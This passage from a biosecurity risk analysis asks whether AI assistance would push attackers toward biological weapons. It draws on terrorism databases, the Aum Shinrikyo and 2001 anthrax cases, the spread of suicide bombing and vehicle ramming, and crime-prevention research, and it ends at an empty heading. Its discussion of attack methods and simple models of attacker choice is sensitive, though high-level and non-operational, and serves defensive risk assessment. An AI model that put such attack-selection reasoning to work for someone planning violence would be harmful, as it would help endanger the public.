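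A stabbing takes no persistence, whereas many attackers would give up on a slow plot. Righetti estimates that among people who put in at least one month of work on a biological weapon, the share still working halves each time the duration doubles, so about 1/*t* of them remain after *t* months. That is a twelfth after a year and one in 24 after two years. The evidence for this curve is loose. Case studies of bomb and biological plots suggest that between 5% and 45% last a year, but they overstate persistence because a plot abandoned early seldom leaves enough of a record to study. Biosecurity specialists and superforecasters guessed that about 5% last that long. Persistence matters most for novices. The respondents' answers imply that 63% of the science graduates who managed to make a virus would be willing to spend a year or more on it.

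#### Control over who gets hurt

Biological weapons have disadvantages beyond those of any difficult weapon, and some people who work in biosecurity think these matter as much as the difficulty. Olvera reports on interviews with such practitioners in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. They think biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it reaches, and can't vaccinate friends and allies without giving the plan away. For almost any practical aim, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

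The behaviour of al-Qaeda and Islamic State fits this account. Righetti cites evidence that both directed their scientists to work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person, rather than on contagious diseases such as Ebola. Both groups claimed to fight for Muslims around the world, and an epidemic would have killed Muslims too.

The argument about control works well only for contagious diseases. Anthrax and ricin stay roughly where the attacker puts them, so the rarity of attacks using them needs another explanation. The argument also assumes that the attacker has someone to protect, which may not be true of a person acting alone. Righetti cites research on online communities that discuss using pathogens and accept that the deaths would be indiscriminate.

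#### Publicity

A simple attack can also bring the attention that many terrorists want more than a high death toll. The 22 completed attacks in the European Union in 2025 killed six people, according to Europol.

But the desire for publicity can also lead an attacker to choose an exotic weapon. Righetti suggests that someone might try to start an epidemic precisely because nobody has ever done so on purpose. The 2001 anthrax letters killed only five people, yet Tin and colleagues report that the American biodefence budget was nearly 11 times larger 13 years later. An attacker who wanted to frighten a government might conclude that an exotic weapon is worth the trouble, although most attackers seem to have concluded otherwise.

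### Unwilling or unable?

All of these reasons assume that attackers could have chosen more complex means, but the record of attacks would look the same if they couldn't. Europol suggests that simple attacks may reflect inexperience or the lack of a network to provide resources and guidance. Binder finds that the people in the CBRN databases generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

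A rough formula shows why the difference matters. Suppose an attacker compares methods by what they offer for each month of work:

*appeal of a method = chance of success × value of success to the attacker ÷ months of work*

An attacker may choose a gun over a more complex weapon because they are unable to make the complex one, so their chance of success is near zero, or because they are unwilling to use it. An unwilling attacker puts little value on success, or even a negative value if the weapon would kill the wrong people. A capable AI system could raise the chance of success and cut the months of work, but this would affect only the attacker who was unable. If an attacker puts a negative value on success, no amount of technical help will make the weapon attractive.

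One way to tell whether attackers prefer simple means or lack the resources for complex ones is to look at what attackers with money, access or expertise chose. By the estimates Righetti uses, Al-Qaeda had an income of about $30 million a year in today's money and spent about $900,000 on the September 11 attacks. It put its largest known effort into hijacking airliners, which took years of planning but no weapons laboratory. That looks like a preference for simple means, although a group can have plenty of money and still lack the right scientists.

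Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal group in Hawaii released an irritant pest-control chemical in nightclubs five times. According to Binder, a fumigation company within the same criminal enterprise also had a considerably more dangerous chemical. Since the group had access to both, its choice of the milder one is evidence of preference. But the group had no apparent wish to kill a crowd, so its choice is little evidence of what someone with that aim would do.

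Other evidence suggests that some attackers use simple means because they are unable to use more complex ones. At least 43% of the attacks in the CBRN database took place during an insurgency, where armed groups often have more money and a safer place to work than terrorists in hiding. Islamic State was responsible for a surge of chemical attacks between 2014 and 2017. If groups move on to chemical weapons when they have the means, a lack of means probably prevented some of the others from doing so. However, insurgents have shown little serious interest in biological weapons. Binder attributes this to limited technical resources but adds that the groups may also have judged the weapons not worth the effort.

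People with scientific training also seem to be overrepresented among those who seek CBRN weapons. Binder's team's database records the education of 148 of its 541 individuals, and 54 of those 148 had some postgraduate education. We would expect a much smaller share if ability had no influence on the choice of weapon. The true proportion is probably lower, because journalists are more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than an ordinary school record.

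Abandoned plots are the most direct evidence that some attackers choose simple means because they can't manage harder ones. Binder counts 32 abandoned CBRN plots, and in at least 12 the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2016, a British couple planned to use ricin and then turned to a bomb. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up on a chemical attack, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and returned to the chemical plan before police stopped it. These plotters had already overcome any initial preference for simple means, and some might have continued if the work had been easier. Binder also thinks many successful conventional attackers may have first considered a CBRN attack and dropped the idea without anyone finding out.

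But a lack of advanced training doesn't fully explain why attackers choose simple means. In the same database, 12 individuals each killed at least five people with CBRN agents, for a total of 203 deaths. Only one of the 12 is known to have had an advanced education, and all 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives. Some of these death tolls may have been unintended, since Binder notes that criminals often cause mass casualties through ignorance or indifference. Still, people without advanced education have carried out very deadly CBRN attacks, and no lone ideological attacker in the database has matched their death tolls. At least some of the extremists who used knives and guns could probably have done something worse.

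#### The missing experts

If people who could make an epidemic weapon chose to kill strangers with guns instead, that would be strong evidence that they prefer simple means, but too few people have both the ability and the motive to test this. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the skills and facilities to misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague estimated only 40 to 70, mainly because he thinks the last stage of the laboratory work is harder and long unsupervised access is rarer.

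Suppose the true number is 20,000, towards the upper end of Sharkey's range. Over 25 years they would accumulate 500,000 person-years. If they commit indiscriminate attacks as often as other people in rich countries, about once per ten million person-years, we would expect 0.05 attacks from the whole group, using any weapon. With Montague's figure we would expect almost none. So we would expect to see no epidemic attacks by American experts even if every violent virologist preferred viruses to guns. We can't infer from the absence of such attacks what a much larger group of newly capable people would choose.

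The rise in knife attacks after 2014 raises the possibility that attackers partly copy one another. Knives did not suddenly become easier to buy or use, so either different people were attacking or attackers had new ideas about how to do it. Righetti mentions sources that describe terrorists as often not very strategic. If attackers do copy one another, their choice of weapon could change quickly without any change in ability, and one widely publicised success with a more complex method might end their preference for simple means.

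The evidence suggests that organised groups with a population to protect are mostly unwilling to use contagious agents, and that chemical and toxin attacks are rare more from inability than unwillingness. There is hardly any evidence either way for lone attackers and epidemic weapons. Interviews with convicted plotters about the weapons they considered and rejected could help. Binder recommends more research on how attackers select weapons, but says that interviewing attackers would be expensive and raise ethical problems.

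### Would AI make the harder weapon more attractive?

Even if attackers choose simple means partly because they can't manage harder ones, AI won't necessarily push them towards harder weapons, because it can help with the simple ones too. Olvera argues that the planning and operational help an AI system gives to someone making a biological weapon also makes bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier. An attacker who compares methods may find that all of them have become easier and still rank them in the same order.

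Suppose an attacker values an epidemic 20 times as much as a bombing. A bombing would take two months and have a 25% chance of success, close to START's figure for explosives. An epidemic weapon would take 12 months and have a 1% chance. Under the formula above, the bombing scores 0.125 and the epidemic weapon about 0.017, so the bombing is 7.5 times as appealing. This ratio stays the same if an AI system doubles both chances of success or halves both amounts of work.

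The relative-cost argument fails when AI helps much more with one weapon than with the other, and there is a reason to expect this. Since 90% of knife attacks already succeed, AI could improve their success rate by about a tenth at most, while a method that succeeds one time in 100 has far more room to improve. In the example, the epidemic weapon overtakes the bombing once its chance of success passes 7.5% if the bombing stays as it was, or 30% if AI makes the bombing certain to succeed. Those would be very large gains for a novice, and they may never happen. But the argument depends on their not happening, and Olvera offers no measurements of how much AI helps with each kind of weapon.

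Almost everyone who starts preparing an attack that takes a weekend will finish, so halving the preparation time prevents almost no dropouts. But if Righetti's curve is right, halving a year-long project doubles the share of attackers who finish. The same proportional saving in time therefore produces more additional attacks with the slow weapon than with the fast one.

The argument also holds only if attackers see the methods as substitutes. A group that wants money or concessions may settle for a cyberattack or a bomb, but someone who wants to kill as much of humanity as possible won't, because no improvement in bombs would make that possible. That person is choosing between an epidemic weapon and doing nothing, and any increase in the chance of success makes an attempt more worthwhile to them. Such people are a tiny fraction of those who commit violence, but they matter most in a threat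 model for epidemic terrorism, and evidence about what the typical terrorist prefers is a poor guide to what they will do.

Olvera accepts that new technology could change the comparison. Robots and automated laboratories could reduce the skill that biology requires without reducing the skill that guns require. Pathogens that affected only people with certain genetic traits, if anyone managed to make them, would partly remove the objection that biological weapons are hard to control, and might attract groups that now have good reason to avoid contagious weapons. Economic upheaval could also produce more people who have a grievance and nobody they want to protect.

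Where the relative-cost argument holds, it is reason to expect more harm from familiar kinds of attack. If AI makes bombings easier and attackers keep using bombs, fewer of their plots will fail. An estimate that covers only biological weapons would miss the additional deaths from these attacks.

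## How quickly have attackers adopted new weapons and methods?

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, mainly for blasting rock, and within a few decades anarchists on several continents were using it to kill. Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* treats dynamite as the model for how lethal technologies reach people outside governments. Cronin distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. Nuclear weapons came from a closed revolution, in which governments could restrict the technology because it was expensive, difficult to develop and secret. In an open revolution, companies sell the technology to anyone who wants it, and hobbyists find new uses for it. Cronin thinks today's digital technologies resemble dynamite more than nuclear weapons.

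Cronin also collected data on 1,291 bombings from the dynamite era. According to War on the Rocks, the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that supply mattered, though factories also tended to be near industrial cities, where there were more anarchists and more newspapers to report on them. Successful bombings drew new people to anarchism, so dynamite may have increased the number of attackers as well as the damage each could do.

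AI systems are commercial products that almost anyone can use. But attackers adopted some methods only decades after they became available, while other methods spread within months.

### Suicide bombing

*Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) found that only 50 of 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and mid-2006, or 6%, used suicide bombing. The materials for an attack could cost as little as $150, so money was not the obstacle. The method was also effective. In a count Horowitz cites, suicide attacks made up 3% of terrorist attacks between 1980 and 2001 but caused almost 48% of the deaths.

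Modern suicide attacks began in Lebanon. Hezbollah carried out its first in November 1982 and became internationally known for the method after the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983. Horowitz dates the first suicide attack by each of 40 groups. Thirteen of them had used the method by the end of 2001, after almost 20 years, and the other 27 followed in the next four and a half years. At the earlier rate, about three groups would have adopted the method in that time.

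The jump in suicide attacks came after September 11, 2001, which publicized the method worldwide, and overlapped with the war in Iraq, which gave new armed groups a powerful enemy. Moghadam's *Motives for Martyrdom* reports that Iraq had more suicide bombings after the 2003 invasion than all other countries had in the preceding 25 years. Because the two events were so close together, it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to imitation and how much to war.

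Horowitz attributes the slow start to the method's demands on an organisation, which has to recruit people who will certainly die, train them differently from its other fighters, and accept the loss of members. Established groups often had habits that made this harder. The Provisional IRA, for example, judged its operations partly by whether its own volunteers survived, and it never adopted the method. Colombia's FARC reportedly tried to adopt it and failed.

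Groups that did adopt it often learned from one another in person. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them members of Hamas, to Lebanon, where Hezbollah apparently trained some of them. Al-Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members, but it still needed training. Despite its theological differences with Hezbollah, it sent operatives to learn from the group before bombing two American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

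In Horowitz's statistical model, a religious group in its first five years had a 50–60% chance of adopting suicide bombing, compared with 15% for one that was 22 years old. For young groups without a religious motive, the chance was about 8%. Horowitz takes this as evidence that new organisations are more flexible. But the model measures age as the years from a group's founding to 2006, so its young groups also formed after suicide bombing had become famous. Horowitz replies that even the early adopters tended to be young when they took it up.

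In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the case and found that it does not support the theory once they correct problems in the research design. They think groups adopt suicide bombing when they need a way to hurt a technologically superior enemy. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for security scholars, they also argue that a group's size measures its flexibility better than its age does. This again raises the question of whether groups that don't adopt a method are unwilling or unable to. AI would speed up adoption much more if they were unable.

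### Vehicle attacks

Driving into a crowd requires no organisation and almost no learning, and hundreds of millions of people have had the means for decades. Yet only 74 terrorist attacks involving vehicles were recorded between 1970 and 2013, fewer than two a year. There were 183 in the next six years, about 30 a year. People's ability to carry out such attacks did not change in 2014, so the rise must have come from more people wanting to attack or from more of them choosing this method. Part of the rise reflects the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, because more than a third of the attacks over the whole period took place in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza.

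Attackers still use vehicle ramming. Jenkins and Butterworth (2025), in *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, counted 27 attacks worldwide in the seven months from November 2024. In July 2026, Dnevnik.ba's *TRAGOM TERORA* (2026) reported that a young man had carried out a deadly van attack on Berlin's Pride festival.

Propaganda alone does not seem to have started the wave of vehicle attacks. Jihadists had urged their followers to attack with vehicles since 2010, as Jenkins and Butterworth note in an earlier study, but the surge came about four years later. Successful attacks may have been more persuasive. In July 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice by driving a lorry through a crowd, and news coverage showed how deadly the method could be. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Into the Crowd* concludes that high-casualty vehicle attacks have "seemingly produced a surge in copycat attacks". The link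 is uncertain because a war or a propaganda campaign can also prompt several people to attack at about the same time.

### Drones and printed guns

Islamic State took less than three years to go from filming its enemies with small commercial drones to a sustained campaign of drone attacks. It was filming by 2014. In October 2016, a drone carrying explosives killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and by early 2017 the group was regularly attacking Iraqi troops from the air around Mosul. An American general later described a 24-hour period in which about 70 drones were flying there.

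Islamic State could buy drones ready-made. It also controlled territory, had workshops and fought on a front line where drones were useful every day. A lone actor in Europe can buy much the same drones but has none of these other advantages, and Europol does not list drones among the methods used in the attacks of 2025.

Printed guns have spread much more slowly, despite attracting wide attention. In 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published files for a pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times within days. Few attackers have used such weapons since. A man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019 carried home-made guns, some with printed parts, and wanted to prove that improvised weapons worked. He killed two people, but the guns jammed repeatedly, which gave other attackers little reason to copy him.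 The fatal shooting of the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024 may have given them more reason, because police said the suspect had a pistol that appeared to be partly printed.

People also have less reason to print a gun when they can get an ordinary one. An American who wants to shoot someone can usually get a factory-made gun, which is more reliable and takes no time to build. In Myanmar, where rebels had trouble finding weapons after the 2021 coup, some made printed guns and fought with them. The files were available in both countries, so the comparison fits Gilli and Gilli's emphasis on need.

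### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of money

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had advantages that few terrorists can match. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult for a study published by CNAS (2011), a Washington think tank. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, describes what they learned. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties there. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

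The cult ran for parliament in 1990 and won hardly any votes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, then ordered his followers to acquire a biological toxin. That year they made a liquid and released it near six targets, including two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member who slipped into a vat of the liquid and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning.

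In the autumn, police arrested three of the leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and returned to the toxin in 1993 after the anthrax attacks also hurt nobody. It was also working on chemical weapons throughout, and these eventually replaced the biological ones. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995 killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

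Danzig attributes the difference to the "hands-on feel" needed to grow bacteria, while people with the right training in chemistry can work from instructions. Researchers call this kind of practical skill tacit knowledge. The cult's chief biologist had little of it for bacteria, because he had trained on viruses. Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved the problem that most probably stopped it, other problems would have stopped it later.

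Asahara drew his own conclusion. He decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

The case partly supports the scarcity argument, because very few attackers are as persistent as the cult was, and its attempts at biological weapons still failed after about three years. Yet the cult caused some of its own problems. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and the cult had a short attention span, even searching for machines to cause earthquakes. Bleek warns that a later group might be less inept. An AI system might have corrected some of the cult's misunderstandings, but it could not have given the members years of laboratory practice or made them report honestly to their leader.

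Police pressure also slowed the cult's weapons work. Danzig and colleagues describe the Japanese police as "remarkably lax" in pursuing the cult, yet occasional police action led it to shelve its weapons programmes several times. The 1990 arrests interrupted the work for more than a year, even though they were unrelated to weapons.

#### One researcher with the right skills

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a government researcher, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. If that conclusion is right, one professional carried out a deadly anthrax attack after a rich organisation with thousands of members had failed to do so.

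The attribution is not certain. Ivins denied involvement and killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to indict him, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *FBI closes book on 2001 anthrax killings*. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) explains that a committee reviewed the laboratory work and found that science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. Investigators also relied on other kinds of evidence.

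The two cases suggest that expertise matters more than money or numbers. This is the best historical support for worrying about uplift, since expertise is what an AI system might provide. But a government researcher also has things that an AI system can't supply, such as a laboratory, materials and a legitimate reason to use both. With a single case, we can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the workplace.

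### What makes a method spread?

The subway attack was a highly visible success by terrorists' standards. *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* describes how people disagreed at the time about whether others would copy it. Many analysts thought the cult had broken a taboo and that more and deadlier attacks were sure to follow, while others thought the cult's technical troubles would discourage imitators. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts still put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%.

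The first group was partly right, since Islamic State later used chemical weapons repeatedly. But that began almost 20 years after the Tokyo attack, and no other terrorist group is known to have attacked a crowd with a nerve agent. The anthrax letters had many imitators, but nearly all of them posted harmless powder, which was easy to do.

The table compares the cases on three conditions that seem to affect how fast a method spreads.

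| Method | Visible success to copy | Ready-made product | Can one person do it? | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide bombing | Beirut, 1983 | No | Seldom | 13 groups in 20 years, then 27 in under five |
| Vehicle attacks | Nice, 2016 | Yes | Yes | From under two a year to about 30 |
| Armed drones | Iraq, 2016–17 | Mostly | Yes, but not a campaign | Fast in war zones, little elsewhere |
| Printed guns | Few | No | Yes | Slow, except where guns are scarce |
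| Nerve agents | Tokyo, 1995 | No | Unlikely | No comparable attack since |

Low cost seems to speed adoption less than one might expect, because suicide bombs were always cheap. The method also has to suit what attackers already want, and suicide bombing did not suit the Provisional IRA. If the method is difficult, attackers need a way to learn it, which for most of this history meant belonging to an organisation with the right contacts.

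These conditions come from a small and skewed set of cases. Researchers study suicide bombing because it spread, and they rarely study the many schemes that attackers tried once or only talked about. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, considered plasma guns and giant mirrors in space. Horowitz avoids part of this problem by including hundreds of groups that never used suicide bombing, but the method he studies is still one that spread. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, a workshop report, states that little is known about how terrorists innovate. Most new methods probably never spread beyond the group that came up with them, so a given method is probably much less likely to catch on than these cases suggest.

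The delays also depend on the starting date. Horowitz starts counting in Lebanon, but some anarchists had carried out suicide bombings around the end of the nineteenth century. If we count from then, the method took about a century to spread.

### Would a first success with AI set off a wave?

A simple model of imitation helps to explain why a sarin attack had so few imitators and a lorry attack may have had many. Suppose every visible success prompts *b* further attempts, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. Then:

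*further successes prompted by each success = b × s*

The wave dies out if each success leads to fewer than one further success on average, but if it leads to more than one, the wave grows until police, falling publicity or a shortage of willing people stops it. Suppose each success inspires five more attempts (*b* = 5). With a method that works 80% of the time, each success leads to four more. With a method that works 5% of the time, it leads to an average of 0.25, and the whole wave comes to about seven attempts, most of which fail. An AI system that raised the chance of success from 5% to 25% would raise that average to 1.25, so a method that previously died out could keep spreading.

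The numbers are invented, and *b* would probably be lower for a weapon that takes a year to make than for a lorry. But the model also shows why a quiet period is hard to interpret. Nobody has anything to imitate until the first success, so the period before it would look the same whether five people would copy that success or none would.

If other attackers take months to copy a weapon, governments have time to restrict supplies after the first attack, and developers have time to strengthen their safeguards.

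For everyday tasks such as writing, translation and planning, AI already meets most of the conditions for fast adoption. It is cheap and ready-made, it suits almost any aim, and a person can use it alone. Cybercriminals and the jihadist group Boko Haram have already adopted it. An attacker who used AI to develop a biological weapon would still have to make the weapon, with no earlier success to copy. The history of difficult methods suggests that most attackers would ignore this use of AI for years, perhaps permanently.

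AI could shorten the delay by teaching attackers some of what they would otherwise have to learn from experienced groups. Al-Qaeda had to send people to Hezbollah to learn suicide bombing, and a lone actor usually has nobody to learn from. With a chatbot as the teacher, methods that used to spread through personal contacts could reach people without any. It would help most with knowledge that can be put into words and least with hands-on skill, such as the skill in working with bacteria that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

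Delay is also less reassuring when the technology improves every few months. The car a terrorist drove in 2016 was not much deadlier than one from 1970. But if attackers take five years to become interested in using AI for a difficult weapon, they will start with the systems available then, which may be far more capable than those developers tested five years earlier. A year without misuse after a model's release is therefore weak evidence about the risk from its successors.

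So far, Europe's security services see no sudden change in terrorism overall. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova et al., 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found the threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". Most of the reports date from 2025, and an assessment of the overall threat could easily miss a few people experimenting with a new method.

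## When an offence becomes harder or easier, do offenders respond?

Difficult attacks may be rare because few people want to commit them, or because the difficulty puts people off. Criminologists can measure the effect of difficulty on more common offences by studying what happens when one becomes harder or easier. Much of this research belongs to situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by making particular offences harder, riskier or less rewarding, without changing offenders' dispositions.

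The approach took shape in the 1970s in the research unit of the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Researchers there had noticed that whether young people ran away from a training school depended more on how the school was run than on their personalities or backgrounds. Ronald Clarke, who later headed the unit, treats offenders in *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997) as people who make choices, though often hasty and badly informed ones. They want money, status, sex or excitement, and they give some thought to the effort and the risk. Clarke thinks this is true of all offenders, "however emotionally aroused or determined".

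Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, express the choice as an inequality. A crime becomes more likely when:

*chance of success × benefits > chance of failure × costs*

The chance of success here is the offender's own estimate. Suppose an offender would lose one unit by failing and gain three by succeeding. They go ahead if the chance of success is above 25%, so a lock that cuts it from 30% to 20% stops them, even though the crime could still succeed. Someone who would gain 30 units goes ahead at anything above about 3%, so the same lock does not change their decision. Small obstacles therefore deter people who are close to undecided, and only evidence can show how many such people there are.

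Derek Cornish and Clarke sorted 25 preventive techniques into five families. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* lists them all, including these examples.

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Immobilisers in cars |
| Increase the risks | Better street lighting |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags that stain stolen clothes |
| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival football fans |
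| Remove excuses | Roadside displays that show drivers their speed |

*Modes of Prevention* (2026), by the British think tank the Police Foundation, has a similar category for making crime more difficult. The category includes limiting access to information and skills, the resources an AI system can most easily supply.

### Suicide after Britain changed its gas

The best-known evidence concerns suicide rather than crime. In 1958, half of the people who killed themselves in England and Wales used domestic gas, which then contained a lot of carbon monoxide. To save money, the gas industry switched from coal-based gas to oil-based gas and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contained no carbon monoxide. In *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, Clarke (2012) gives the yearly figures from his study with Pat Mayhew, and the table shows five of those years.

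| Year | Suicides by gas | By other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | 2,368 | 3,346 | 5,714 |
| 1970 | 511 | 3,429 | 3,940 |
| 1975 | 23 | 3,670 | 3,693 |
| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 | 3,944 |

Gas suicides almost disappeared and the total fell by 26%. (Clarke's text puts the fall at 35%, which matches the drop from the peak in 1963 to the low in 1975.)

The column for other methods matters as much, because some people may have switched. Criminologists call it displacement when a blocked offender moves to another target, time, place, method or offence. Suicides by other methods rose by 1,275 over the whole period, almost half the fall in gas suicides. But more than half of that rise came before 1963, by which time gas suicides had fallen by only a tenth. Between 1963 and 1975, gas suicides fell by 2,345 and other suicides rose by 324. Unless other suicides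 would have fallen anyway, at most about one person in seven switched during those years.

*The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides declined in every age group of both sexes as the carbon monoxide content of gas fell, which makes coincidence unlikely. It also found that suicide by other methods generally became more common, markedly so in some groups. Unemployment is one possible reason. *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt) reports a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by other methods from 1955 to 1980, but any two figures that both rise over 25 years will tend to correlate.

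The gas change seemed to have less effect in Scotland and the Netherlands. *Crime as Opportunity*, a later note by Clarke and Mayhew, concludes that other kinds of suicide happened to be rising there at the same time and hid the benefit. That may be right, but it is hard to test an explanation that treats the increase in other methods as a coincidence.

Even so, the English figures are striking because a great many people apparently did not turn to other available methods, though few decisions are more serious. The comparison with terrorism is imperfect, because a suicidal crisis can pass before a person finds another method. A political grievance can last for years, which gives an extremist more time to find an alternative.

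### Stolen cars and motorcycles

Car makers in England began fitting steering locks to all new cars in January 1971. *Situational measures and mechanisms* compares London figures from 1969 and 1973. Thefts of new cars fell from 192 to 47, but thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871, and the total went from 917 to 918. Thieves seem to have moved to unprotected cars almost one for one. In Germany, all cars had to have the locks, so thieves couldn't switch to older ones, and thefts fell immediately and stayed lower.

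Germany introduced a motorcycle helmet law in 1980 and enforced it more strictly over the following years, which had the unintended effect of greatly reducing motorcycle theft. Motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Car thefts rose by about 6,000, while bicycle thefts rose at first but ended lower than they began. Clarke argues that many motorcycle thefts were unplanned, and that anyone riding away without a helmet now attracted attention. A professional thief could easily have brought a helmet, so the size of the fall suggests that many thieves had been acting on impulse.

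Obstacles can also lose their effect as offenders learn. Car thieves worked out how to defeat steering locks but found electronic immobilisers much harder. The Police Foundation thinks better security probably explains the large international falls in burglary and vehicle crime since the mid-1990s. That is plausible, though many other things changed over the same 30 years.

### How often do offenders switch?

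*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. According to Clarke's summary, 68 found no displacement, and where displacement did occur it was never complete, although it came very close in the case of the London car thefts. Across 574 separate observations from these evaluations, the review found displacement in 26% and diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime beyond the measure's intended reach, in 27%. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that diffusion happens partly because offenders are unsure how far the increased risk extends.

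When an offence becomes harder, people often don't switch to another because the alternative is harder still or because they think it is morally worse. On the London Underground, passengers used to wrap ten-pence coins in foil and pass them off as 50-pence coins. The fake one-pound coins that appeared later probably came from different people, since making them required metalworking equipment and the two kinds of fake turned up at different stations. Officials had assumed that the same people were responsible for both. Clarke adds that many people would steal something small from an employer, but very few would mug an old woman in the street.

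These reviews probably miss some displacement. Researchers usually look for it in nearby places and similar crimes, so a burglar who turns to fraud or moves to another city will not appear in their data. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that the reviewers recorded evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and it advises using the figures only as a general guide. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) point out in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* that earlier reviewers often had to rely on whether a study reported displacement. Their own meta-analysis is more rigorous, but it examines whether police operations in particular places move crime nearby, not whether an attacker would exchange one weapon for another.

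### Hijackers, with and without a cause

Aircraft hijacking is the best test of whether this applies to terrorists. American airports began using metal detectors and inspecting carry-on bags in early 1973. According to Dugan and colleagues, the economist William Landes estimated that without screening and a higher risk of arrest, 41 to 67 more hijackings would have occurred between 1973 and 1976. There were 11 in that period, so by that estimate the measures prevented about four-fifths or more of the hijackings that would otherwise have happened. The estimate may be too high, because hijacking for ransom had peaked in 1972 and might have declined anyway.

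Many of those hijackers had no political cause. Some wanted to get to Cuba and others wanted money, like the man known as D.B. Cooper, who in 1971 parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared. Dugan and colleagues collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide from 1931 to 2003 and analysed in detail the 828 before 1986. Attempts became less frequent after airports introduced metal detectors and posted police at checkpoints. Fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba once Cuba made hijacking a crime. But when the researchers separated the hijackers by motive, the drop was statistically significant only for non-terrorist attempts. A smaller effect on terrorists could have gone undetected.

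In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler studied transnational terrorist attacks in each quarter from 1968 to 1988. They found that metal detectors did reduce hijackings, but that kidnappings, assassinations and hostage-taking in buildings increased. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other attacks that were complicated to organise. The two studies disagree about whether screening reduced hijackings by terrorists, but neither gives much reason to think it reduced terrorism overall.

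A review described in CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of what works against crime, pooled five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about six per period and other terrorist attacks rose by about seven, with no significant change in the combined total. Four of the five used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they probably cover many of the same events and don't independently confirm the result. A review of counter-terrorism research, summarised by Public Safety Canada, found almost no high-quality evaluations.

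So ordinary hijackers seem to have given up, while at least some terrorists chose another kind of attack. Clarke counts hijacking among the successes of situational prevention. That is fair for hijacking itself, but whether it is also a success against terrorism depends on how harmful the replacement attacks are. A hijacking and a kidnapping may do similar harm, but an epidemic would do far more than a shooting. Some of the plotters in Binder's data who gave up on CBRN weapons planned conventional attacks instead. If an obstacle leads someone who wants to start an epidemic to use a bomb instead, the number of attackers stays the same but expected deaths may fall enormously.

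Hijackings also provide estimates of *b*, the number of further attempts that each success prompts in the model of imitation. Dugan and colleagues describe a study by Robert Holden of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Each successful hijacking for ransom led to an average of two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75. Failed hijackings had no such effect. If *b* is two, a wave of imitation can sustain itself only if more than half of the attempts succeed. An obstacle that makes attempts fail can therefore also prevent later attempts, including those by people who never encounter the obstacle.

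### Police action against rented cyberattacks

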